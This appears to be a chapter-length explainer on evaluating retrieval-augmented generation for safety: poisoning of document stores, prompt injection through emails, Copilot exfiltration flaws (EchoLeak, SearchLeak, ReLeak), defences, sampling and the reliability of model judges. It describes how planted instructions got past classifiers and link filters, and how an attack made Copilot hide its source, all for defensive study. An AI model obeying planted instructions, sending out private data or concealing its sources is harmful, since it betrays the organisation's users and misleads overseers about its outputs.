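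If two managers edit the shop's handbook, only those two can affect the answers. Once the shop connects its complaints mailbox so that employees can ask about a customer's case, anyone with an email address can add text to the document store. Microsoft 365 Copilot is open to outsiders in the same way, because although only an organisation's staff can use it, it searches their mailboxes, files and Teams chats, and mailboxes accept messages from strangers, as Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. An agent that saves notes can also carry planted text from one session into the next.

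A planted document can contain a false statement for the model to repeat or an instruction for it to follow.

### Planted falsehoods

Suppose someone wants the shop's cashiers to believe that customers have 90 days to claim a refund. A text with that false deadline has to meet two conditions. The retriever must fetch it when a cashier asks about refunds, and the generator must then base its answer on it. The chance of success is therefore

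```
P(success) = P(text is fetched) · P(answer follows the text | text is fetched)
```

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced this kind of attack, using texts written to meet both conditions. It measured the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted questions that get the answer the attacker wanted. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, the rate was 97% with five planted texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones. The size of the store gives little protection because the generator receives only the few texts that rank highest.

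The attacker in that test knew the exact questions in advance and could add five texts to the store for each one. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needs only one text per question and still did better than earlier attacks. Other attacks aim at a whole topic, so the attacker doesn't need to know how anyone will word a question.

Later work also found that the early success rates overestimate how often attacks succeed against systems in practical use. *DisarmRAG* (2025) reports that earlier attacks fail under realistic configurations. *Confundo* (2026) attributes the high rates to simplified tests, such as those with documents too short to need splitting into chunks. In a real system, splitting might separate the part of a planted text that matches the question from the part with the false answer. The risk remains, though, because each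 paper also presents a stronger attack designed for realistic conditions.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on each of five models. The attack succeeded in 7 scenarios with GPT-5.3, 9 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. With so few scenarios, the gap between GPT-5.3 and Claude could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.3 and Llama 4 is probably real. The paper concludes that open-weight models are far more vulnerable, but Llama 4 was the only open-weight model it tested. Successful attacks didn't always produce dangerous output. Claude's answers broke safety rules in only 1 of the 15 scenarios.

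This attack needs the retriever to fetch two planted documents together, and how often that happened depended on the document collection. With a collection of security questions, the retriever fetched both in 44.4% of attempts, and the overall success rate was 11.1%. With FEVER, a fact-checking collection, it always fetched both, but none of the attempts counted as stealthy. An operator therefore can't assume that a success rate measured on other documents applies to their own.

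The second condition also depends on what the model already knows. In *RAG-Stress*, models kept many of their correct answers despite a false passage, but a model would have no prior knowledge of the shop's refund deadline to contradict the false text.

### An attack or an honest mistake

Suppose the system answers "90 days" and cites a page that gives 90 days. The trace shows which passage the retriever fetched, where it ranked and what the model wrote. It would look the same whether an attacker planted the page or a manager typed the wrong number, because in both cases the generator read the passage correctly and the citation supports the answer.

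Any evidence of intent is in the store's records, so the system needs to save each passage's author, date and version along with the trace. If a new account added four pages in one afternoon, all giving the same false deadline in different words and nothing else useful, an honest mistake is hard to believe. A page that closely repeats the wording of one likely question is also suspicious. An old edition with last year's date, or a single wrong digit in an otherwise useful page, is probably an accident.

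The shop's records don't always show whether an attacker planted a false page. Several published attacks present the false text as a correction or an update, and *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) points out that a legitimate update has the same form. If a false correction comes from an account that often edits the handbook, the editor may have made a mistake or an attacker may have stolen the password. An honest employee may also have copied the claim from a web page that an attacker wrote. The edit log would then name the employee, and the shop would have no record of the attacker.

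Software can help to find the passage that caused a bad answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents a method that scores how responsible each passage was, and tests it on nine attacks. Five were designed to produce particular false answers, and four to make the system decline to answer. An evaluator could easily mistake the result of those four for ordinary abstention and look for a missing page. Finding the responsible passage doesn't show whether its author was lying or careless. If the answer returns to "30 days" when the evaluator removes the passage and runs the question again, the passage caused the error in either case.

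Either way, the shop should correct the page. If the text might be an attack, the shop should also check everything else the same account added and find out how the text got in.

### Planted instructions

The generator receives its instructions and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence forces it to treat only the instructions as commands. Developers can label the passages, but the labels are text too. Training can make a model less likely to obey commands in a passage, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore them.

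The system also cannot delete every request from the passages it fetches, because users sometimes need those requests. For example, if a cashier asks what a customer wants the shop to do, the answer is in the requests in the customer's email. Ravia considers input to language models extremely hard to validate because it has no fixed structure, unlike a form field that should contain a date.

A planted instruction still has to be fetched, but it doesn't need to convince anyone, and any question that brings up the document can trigger it. In the shop, an instruction in a complaint email might lead the assistant to collect details from the private dispute notes and send them out. The permission filter would not prevent this, because the manager who asked the question is allowed to read those notes.

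Ravia calls this a scope violation, meaning that text from outside the organisation leads the model to use the organisation's internal data without the user's consent. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a blog post named after Ravia's report, the software developer Simon Willison describes the three conditions for such a theft: the system has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can write, and it can send data out. He calls the combination "the lethal trifecta".

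### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Copilot met all three conditions. Aim Security found the first of these flaws, EchoLeak, in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Aim Security published the details on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). An attacker only had to send an email. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, Copilot followed the instructions in it, and private data left the company without the recipient clicking anything. Anything in the conversation was at risk, including earlier messages and files Copilot had fetched.

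Microsoft's safeguards included a classifier meant to keep planted instructions away from the model, a filter that removed links to outside sites, and a restriction on where the browser could load images from. The attack got past all of them, so *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes it as a chain of bypasses. The attack also got Copilot to leave the planted email out of its source references. An evaluator who read only the answer and its citations would therefore have missed the cause, although the email would be in a saved prompt.

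Ravia knew of no setting that an administrator could have changed to prevent the attack, and reports that Microsoft confirmed it had affected no customers. Ravia leads the research team that found the flaw, and the team's company sells protection against such attacks. This commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about the product advice, but not to doubt that the flaw existed, since Microsoft fixed it.

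SearchLeak, which became public in June 2026, differs slightly from attacks that need no click. The victim had to click a link, so it doesn't show that retrieved text alone was enough. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) lists login codes, emails, meeting details and company files among the data an attacker could have taken. Microsoft's advisory of 4 June, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classes the flaw as command injection, in which software fails to neutralise parts of its input that can act as commands.

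The link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary link filters were unlikely to stop it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*. Microsoft marked the flaw critical but scored its severity at only 6.5 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5. EchoLeak had scored 9.3, according to The Next Web. Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers. The researchers had demonstrated the attack but had not seen anyone use it.

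On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more Copilot flaws that needed no click from the user. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes how instructions planted in emails could use these flaws to steal data. As with EchoLeak, the user didn't have to open the email; Copilot only had to retrieve it while answering an ordinary question. The data got out in different ways, because Copilot had gained new abilities since EchoLeak.

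Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, which gives a range for how long each fix took:

| How data could leave | Date of the fix | Days from report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran in an isolated environment | 17 September | 28 to 50 |
| Office or PDF files that Copilot created | 11 November | 83 to 105 |
| An image in Copilot's reply, loaded through Microsoft's Bing service | 15 November | 87 to 109 |

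Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* that Microsoft had promised in its documentation that the environment for running code had no network traffic in or out. Microsoft rated that flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6. When the attack used a file the assistant created, the data left one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, even if the employee never opened the file. A trace that stops at the answer would not record this, so an evaluator would also need a log of the files the assistant created and the connections that background services made.

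*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Microsoft's advisory, customers don't need to do anything. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. This is weaker evidence than the assurance about EchoLeak, which came from Microsoft. Microsoft runs the servers and can check their records, while an outside research team may not see an attack.

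### Controlling what enters the store

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* classified 135 works by the point in the pipeline where an attack or defence first acts. Of the 64 works on attacks, 42 study attacks that start by putting harmful content in the store. Of the 56 works on defences, only 4 study defences that act at that point, while 12 cover defences during retrieval, 21 cover defences after it, and 19 concern access and confidentiality.

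These counts cover research papers, not company practice. Experts chose 132 of the works from 552 that qualified, so a different choice could have changed the numbers. Restricting who may edit a folder is also routine administration, so few people would write a paper about it. Still, a gap of 42 to 4 is large, and keeping a text out of the store prevents it from misleading anyone.

The shop can let only two managers edit the handbook, and it can keep customers' emails in a separate index that the system doesn't search for policy questions. These measures would have stopped the false refund deadline. They don't help if an attacker steals a manager's password or a manager adds a false claim in good faith. They also don't work for a mailbox or the open web, where the purpose is to accept text from strangers.

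Some systems attach a verifiable record of origin to each document. This record can prove that a page came from a company's head office, for example, and that nobody has altered it since, but the page may still contain the head office's own mistakes.

### Checking sources during retrieval

A system can give more weight to sources with a good record, or compare passages and prefer what most of them support. If a planted passage gives 90 days and four others give 30, a system that compares them will choose 30. But a private fact may appear on only one page, in which case an attacker who plants two texts has the majority.

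*RobustRAG*, one of the defences in the survey, processes passages separately and combines the results. It can guarantee a correct answer to some questions if genuine passages sufficiently outnumber planted ones. The guarantee covered 69% to 71% of questions in a multiple-choice set but only 31% to 38% in a set without answer options.

Other filters look for text that seems unnatural. They can catch strings that a program has tuned to rank highly, but many planted texts are fluent prose. Test results also depend on who wrote the planted texts. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, a filter that measures how predictable wording is failed to catch only 6.2% of planted texts that the researchers had generated from an earlier attack's template. The same method could not pick out the texts written by the attack's creators. A team that tests a filter only on its own imitations may greatly overestimate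 how well protected it is.

### Separating documents from instructions

Defences at this stage try to keep the model from following instructions in the passages it retrieves. A classifier can scan each passage for commands, or the system can limit how passages influence one another inside the model. Neither is very effective against a planted falsehood, which needn't contain a command. Microsoft's classifier, the best-known example of the limits of this approach, failed against EchoLeak. Faisal reports that more than a year later, Microsoft's protections against planted instructions blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks.

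### Closing the ways out

If the assistant can't send data anywhere, an instruction to steal data fails even when the model obeys it. This restriction is useful because software can enforce it without understanding any text. The survey doesn't treat it as a separate layer, but the Copilot flaws show how important it is.

A limit on where the system can send data has to cover every route out. A list of approved addresses doesn't prevent leaks if an attacker can get data out through a service on the list. In one ReLeak attack, the data left through Microsoft's own Bing. Each new ability, such as showing images, creating files or running code, may also open a route that existing rules don't cover. Even closing every route doesn't prevent false answers, since those only have to reach the employee who asked.

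### Checking the answer

A final check can scan the answer for private data or unexpected links before anyone sees it, but it would miss data that leaves in a separate file. A faithfulness check would not catch a planted falsehood, because a retrieved passage does support the claim. One defence in the survey compares figures across sources and over time, which could flag a deadline that jumps from 30 days to 90. It would also flag a real extension by the shop, so somebody would have to confirm the change.

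### How well defences work

Most papers judge a defence by how much it lowers the attack success rate. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with clean and planted documents, each with and without a defence. They found that defences sometimes produced the attacker's answer to questions that had not received it without the defence. For example, if 40 of 100 questions get the planted answer without a defence and 12 get it with one, the defence may have prevented 32 bad answers and introduced 4 new ones. Finding those 4 requires comparing the results question by question, because the success rate shows only the net change.

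The measure may also count an answer that mentions the false claim without endorsing it, such as "One email gives 90 days, but the handbook rule is 30." That answer is probably the most useful one a cashier could get. Dahal and Xiong found that changing the criteria could change which defence ranked highest.

Few of the defences in the survey have been tested against an attacker who knew how they worked. Such an attacker can study several safeguards in a row and keep revising a single email until it passes them all, as happened in the EchoLeak research. So three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks may let through more than the one in a thousand (0.1³) expected if they failed independently. The survey therefore recommends a control at each stage of the pipeline, each tested separately against an attacker who knows everything about it except secrets such as keys.

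The shop could also remove one of Willison's three conditions. It could stop the assistant that reads complaint emails from searching the private dispute notes, though managers would then have to look up the notes themselves. Or it could keep both sources and allow only plain text in replies, with no links, images, files or code. This would make the assistant less useful but block the routes used in the Copilot cases. Neither change would correct a false refund deadline, so the shop would still need to control who edits the handbook.

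## What examples prove and how they become rates

One bad answer proves that a failure can happen, which disproves any claim that it never does. The ReLeak researchers, for example, disproved Microsoft's promise about Copilot's isolated code environment by getting data out of it. An example's trace may also show how the failure happened, as in the typhoon case, where the missing chunk never named the Philippines.

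One example can't show how often a failure occurs or whether a repair works. The generator chooses words partly at random, so the handbook system might promise to refund postage in 60% of its runs on the same question. If a developer changes something irrelevant and reruns the question once, there is a 40% chance that the fault will seem fixed. Even a real repair may break other answers, so the developer also has to rerun questions that the system used to answer correctly.

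### How evaluators choose cases

Authors usually pick examples by hand because they are clear or striking. The Missouri camping law and the altered Birmingham quotes help readers recognise a kind of fault, but such a fault could occur in one answer in ten or one in ten thousand.

Other evaluators hunt for failures, for example with difficult questions or known attacks. A hunt finds more kinds of fault for the same amount of reading, so it suits rare and serious harms. But the share of failures it finds depends on how the evaluators searched. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built a test set called TRIVIA+ from questions on which a large model's answer shared very few words with the reference answer, because they expected more hallucinations there. In the resulting set, 35% of the answers contain a hallucination. The set is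 useful for testing hallucination detectors, since that requires many cases of hallucination, but the 35% figure doesn't estimate how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use.

To estimate a rate, an evaluator needs a random sample, in which every answer has the same chance of selection. The rate applies only to the collection sampled. For *RAGTruth*, a set of nearly 18,000 answers labelled for hallucinations, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) drew search questions at random but kept only those about daily life, to make labelling easier. Their rates are therefore weak evidence of how often answers to legal questions contain hallucinations.

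A team can combine a hunt with random sampling if it weights the results. Suppose the shop's system gives 10,000 answers a month, of which 500 mention sale goods, where the team expects trouble. The team reads 100 random answers from those 500 and finds 20 failures, then reads 100 from the other 9,500 and finds one. Pooling the two samples gives 21 failures in 200, or 10.5%. The correct estimate weights each group by its size:

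```
0.05 · 0.20 + 0.95 · 0.01 = 0.0195
```

The monthly failure rate is about 2%, less than a fifth of the pooled figure.

### How many answers to read

If a system fails at rate p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n random answers is

```
P(none seen) = (1 − p)^n
```

When given documents, Llama-3-8B answered about 9% of harmful questions unsafely. At that rate, someone who reads 20 answers would see no failures about 15% of the time (0.91^20), and someone who reads 50 would see none about 1% of the time (0.91^50). So 20 answers are enough for a first look at common faults, but too few to declare a system safe.

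The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate when a sample contains no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample of n answers would contain at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Fifty answers without a failure give a bound of about 6%, so a shop that gets 1,000 questions a month could still give up to 60 bad answers. Lowering the bound to 1% requires reading about 300 answers without finding a failure.

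The estimated failure rate needs a range when a sample contains failures, too. Nine failures in 100 answers give an estimate of 9%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 16%.

These calculations don't work for 50 rewordings of one question, because the system will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong. The calculations can also hide a fault that affects only a few users. If 5% of questions are about sale goods, a random sample of 50 will contain about two or three, so the system could get every such question wrong and still look fairly good.

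### Readers whose criteria change

A count also assumes that the reader judged the last answer by the same rule as the first. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that this consistency is hard to maintain. They watched as nine professionals who build products with language models graded a model's output. The standard task was to extract named entities from 100 tweets.

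Two participants wanted every extracted entity to be a proper noun, and at first they marked an output as bad if even one was not. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Other participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. One participant twice marked an output as bad even though it did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

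Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading is also how they find out what their criteria are. The researchers conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before reading the outputs, and that tools should let people revise criteria and grades together.

That is good advice for finding faults, but a rate needs one fixed rule. Suppose a reader of the shop's answers starts by failing every answer that gives "30 days" without adding "from delivery", then decides after 50 answers that this is acceptable. The failure rate will seem to fall, although the system hasn't changed. The reader can avoid this by settling the definition of a failure on one batch and then labelling a fresh random sample. If the definition has to change again, the reader should relabel the whole sample.

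### The same questions without retrieval

A failure rate for a RAG system doesn't show that the RAG module caused the failures, because the bare model might have failed on the same questions. To find out, an evaluator has to run each question with and without retrieval. Suppose a team does this with 200 harmful questions:

| | Safe without retrieval | Unsafe without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Safe with retrieval | 180 | 2 |
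| Unsafe with retrieval | 14 | 4 |

The rate of unsafe answers is 9% with retrieval (18 of 200) and 3% without (6 of 200). The table also shows which examples to read. The 14 answers that became unsafe with retrieval are evidence against the module. The four that were unsafe in both runs can be explained without retrieval, so presenting one of them as a retrieval failure would mislead readers.

McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be due to chance. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) used it in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* to compare two judge prompts on the same answers. It suits this case because the same questions were tested with and without retrieval. The test counts only the 16 questions whose outcome changed. If retrieval made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14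 to 2 would occur only 0.4% of the time. A split of 6 to 2 would be much weaker evidence, since chance would produce one at least that uneven 29% of the time.

One run of each kind may not be enough, since the same model can answer differently the next time. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran their safety benchmark once and warn that repeated runs might give different results. Adding retrieval also changes the instruction and lengthens the prompt. Their condition with random documents helps separate out the effect of length, because it keeps the prompt long but removes the relevant text.

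Runs without retrieval can also expose a bad test. If a model already knows the answers, the system will score well even if its retriever is poor. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, measured how often three models answered well-known test questions correctly without documents. They then used a program called SeedRG to rewrite the questions and source texts with invented names, much as RIKER uses invented facts. For example, "Hurlingham Reggae Band" became "Mellow Vibes Harmony". The program asked a model each new question three times without documents and rejected the question if any answer was right.

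| Model | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, rewritten | WikiHop, original | WikiHop, rewritten | QASC, original | QASC, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 62.9% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 13.5% | 38.6% | 12.9% | 82.0% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 4.1% | 40.0% | 5.7% | 77.0% | 16.0% |

The figures for QASC are high partly because its questions are multiple-choice and a model can guess. The samples were also small, with 74, 70 and 100 questions.

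The rewritten questions separated retrieval systems that had similar scores on the originals. With GPT-5, four systems scored within 2.7 points of each other on the original HotpotQA questions, a difference of two questions. On the rewritten ones, the range was 17.6 points, or 13 questions.

Liu and colleagues argue that the rewritten questions are as hard as the originals because the program checks that the chain of facts has the same structure, but their accuracy figures make this less certain. When GPT-5 received the correct documents, it correctly answered 83.8% of the original HotpotQA questions but only 43.2% of the rewritten ones. Some of that drop must have occurred because the model could no longer draw on memory, but some rewritten texts may also be confusing or inconsistent. A team that invents its own test documents should therefore have people check that the questions can be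 answered from them.

### Scoring answers claim by claim

Reading 300 answers takes days, so many teams have a language model score them. RAGAS, introduced in *Ragas* (2023), is a widely used tool for this. *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) describes how it scores faithfulness. RAGAS first prompts the model to write one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. A second prompt contains the passages and the statements, and the model responds with a short explanation and then a yes or no verdict for each statement. The score is the share of statements that get a "yes".

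Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, give an example that shows where such a check can go wrong. A company's policy has four sentences. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity. The free trial lasts 14 days. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days. A user asks about the rules for the free trial, and the answer makes five claims:

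| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users. | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required. | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days. | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension of the free trial. | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support. | Not mentioned |

Two of the five claims have support, so faithfulness is 40%. But one of those two, the claim about the extension, depends on three separate sentences. A checker that looked at only two neighbouring sentences at a time would find no support for it and give a score of 20%. RT4CHART, Yu, Zhang and colleagues' checker, therefore checks each claim against short stretches of text first and then against the whole text.

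The score also depends on what counts as a failure. The tool DeepEval penalises only claims that the passages contradict, so it would ignore the invented email support and score this answer at 60%. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used DeepEval to test several retrieval methods, which scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness. Answers written without passages scored 0.978, because they had nothing to contradict.

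Two other tools, ARES and RAGChecker, ask more of the people who use them and give more in return:

| Tool | What people supply | How it checks | What it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | No labels or reference answers | A general language model follows fixed prompts. | Scores for faithfulness, relevance of the answer and relevance of the passages |
| ARES | A few example questions and a small set of human-labelled answers | Small models judge the answers, after training on questions and answers that a larger model generated from the documents. | Rates for the same three qualities, adjusted with the human labels, with confidence intervals |
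| RAGChecker | A reference answer for every question | A language model compares the claims in the answer, the reference and the passages. | Separate scores for the retriever and the generator |

RAGChecker uses a reference answer, so it can check whether a claim is correct as well as whether the retrieved passages support it. RAGAS would give full marks to an answer of "14 days" taken from last year's handbook, but RAGChecker would mark it as false and trace it to a retrieved passage. It counts unsupported claims as hallucinations if they are false and as the model's own knowledge if they are true. Somebody has to write correct reference answers and keep them up to date.

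RAGAS is convenient during development. RAGChecker is better for locating faults. ARES suits a team that wants a rate for its own documents and can label some answers by hand.

### How well judges match human labels

*Ragas* reported that its scores closely matched human judgements, especially for faithfulness and answer relevance. Tests on larger collections have been less encouraging. For RAGTruth, two people independently labelled each answer. They agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination and 78.8% of the time on where. GPT-4 Turbo caught 97.9% of the answers people had labelled as hallucinated, but only 46.9% of the answers it flagged had that label.

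That was in early 2024. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the question-answering part of RAGTruth. It caught 85.6% of the hallucinated answers, and 48.2% of the answers it flagged were actually hallucinated. On TRIVIA+, which has longer passages, the figures were 82.1% and 60.1%. Its F1 score, which combines those two measures, fell from 0.71 on passages under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000.

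Some of these apparent false alarms were correct, because the human labels were incomplete. When other annotators went over 408 of the RAGTruth answers again, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865, according to Yu, Zhang and colleagues. The new annotators may have been stricter as well as more careful, but a tenfold increase is hard to explain by strictness alone. On the new labels, detectors compare as follows:

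| Detector | Share of hallucinated answers caught | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara's detection model | 26.9% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt for the whole answer | 63.0% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, checking claim by claim | 71.8% | 84.5% |
| GLM-4.7, checking claim by claim | 98.3% | 80.8% |

Checking claim by claim helped GPT-4o mini, but changing the model helped more. Vectara's model raised no false alarms but missed nearly three-quarters of the hallucinated answers. It did better on a larger relabelled set, where it caught 60.8%. If the version behind Vectara's public leaderboard misses a similar share, the true hallucination rates are well above the published ones.

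People make mistakes on this task too. After Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels for each sentence. Reference labels from a model are cheaper but can greatly inflate a judge's score. When the team gave its judge a few worked examples, the judge's F1 was 0.93 against labels from a model and 0.69 against the human labels.

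Raw agreement also makes judges look more reliable than they are. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges of chat answers and calculated that 85% raw agreement on one test corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48. The problem is worse when failures are rare. In *ragR* (2026), a RAGAS-style scorer agreed strongly with two human annotators overall, but in three experiments where nearly all the statements had support, kappa was between −0.01 and 0.30. It was this low because the scorer and the annotators seldom picked out the same unsupported statements, which are the ones a safety evaluator is looking for.

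A model judge's labels can also differ from human labels because its prompt uses the wrong criterion. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general questions for factual correctness, then tried different prompts on seven model judges. When told to check whether the reference answer supported everything in an answer, the judges rejected true details that the short reference didn't mention. Telling them to check factual correctness instead brought their labels closer to the human ones for most pairs of judge and answering model. In a RAG system, though, support is often the right thing to measure.

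### Judges that look for different harms

Disagreement is just as serious when judges look for harmful answers. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared the three safety judges in their benchmark. The kappa between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard was 0.66, while ShieldGemma's kappas with those two were 0.47 and 0.48.

The overall rates conceal how much the judges differ by subject:

| Kind of question | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard | At least two judges |
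|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 13.0% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% | 19.8% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| All questions | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% | 17.4% |

Five models each answered 20 questions about fraud under four conditions, giving 400 answers. Llama Guard 3 flagged 59, WildGuard flagged 65, and ShieldGemma flagged one. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit text, so they probably don't cover fraud. A shop that used only ShieldGemma to check for advice on backdating receipts would find almost nothing and might conclude that its system was safe.

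A majority vote doesn't fully solve this. ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, so an answer about fraud needs flags from both of the other judges to count as harmful, while an answer about chemical weapons can get its two votes from different pairs of judges. Comparisons between conditions were more dependable, because the trends stayed broadly the same whichever judge the researchers used. A judge may therefore be reliable enough to show that retrieval made answers worse, but not to measure how many answers are harmful.

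### Correcting a judged rate

If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can correct the total. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of bad answers it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of good answers it passes. The flagged answers are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

```
flagged rate = sensitivity · true rate + (1 − specificity) · (1 − true rate)
```

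Solving for the true rate gives

```
true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
```

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of 1,000 answers. The corrected rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. As a check, 93 bad answers would produce about 75 correct flags and the other 907 would produce about 45 false ones, for a total of about 120 flags.

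The correction comes from 1978 work on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that also covers the uncertainty in the judge's own error rates. To estimate those rates, the team needs people to label some answers. If they had labelled 100 bad and 100 good answers in this example, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 15%. Judging more answers automatically would hardly narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels.

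When failures are rare, false alarms on good answers matter most, so labeling more good answers than bad ones narrows the interval. With the same error rates, labeling 180 good and 20 bad answers would shrink it from about 13 points to 11. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

The formula can also show that a judge is too weak to measure the failure rate. If the judge in the example flagged only 4% of answers, the result would be negative, because false alarms alone should account for 5%. The team could conclude only that failures are too rare for this judge to measure.

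Leung and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o, differently. They read a sample of the answers it had flagged and found that 92.9% were wrong. At that rate, about 773 of the 832 flagged answers were real errors, but this count leaves out the errors GPT-4o missed. If they had also read 100 of the 2,276 answers it passed and found two wrong, the estimate would be 773 + 0.02 × 2,276, or about 819.

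The share of flags that are right, such as 92.9%, doesn't carry over to a different system, or to the same system after a repair. When there are fewer real errors, false alarms make up more of the flags. If GPT-4o had missed no errors and raised false alarms on good answers at the same rate as before, only about 87% of the 534 flags after the repairs would be right. Sensitivity and specificity don't change just because failures become rarer, which is the main reason Lee and colleagues prefer a correction based on them.

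The judge's error rates can still differ between systems. Suppose the same judge flags 12% of the answers from each of two systems, but the second system uses longer passages, on which the judge's specificity is only 0.90. The corrected rates are 9.3% for the first system and 2.9% for the second. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against sharing one set of human labels between systems without a good reason. This also applies to runs with and without retrieval, because the judge sees quite different answers in each.

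### What to publish with an example

A reader can't weigh a published failure without knowing where it came from. Every example should come with:

- the question, the passages the model received and the full answer
- the date, the models, the instruction and the version of the document store
- how the evaluators found the case (by hand-picking, a hunt or a random sample) and how many answers they looked through
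- the definition of the failure, and whether it changed during the reading
- how often the failure recurred in repeated runs, with and without retrieval

If the passages contain private text or dangerous instructions, the evaluators should replace those details and state that they have done so.

A report should also give the number of failures and answers behind each rate, include a confidence interval, and identify the judge, whether human or model. For a model judge, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends reporting whether the rate is raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, how accurate the judge was, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers.

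On 12 October, the system told an employee that the shop refunds postage and cited the returns rule, which doesn't mention postage. The evaluators found this response in a random sample of 200 of the month's 4,000 answers. Two people, using a definition they had written beforehand, found unsupported promises in 18 of the 200, or 9%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 14%. When the evaluators repeated the question ten times, the system promised to refund postage in seven runs with retrieval and in one without.
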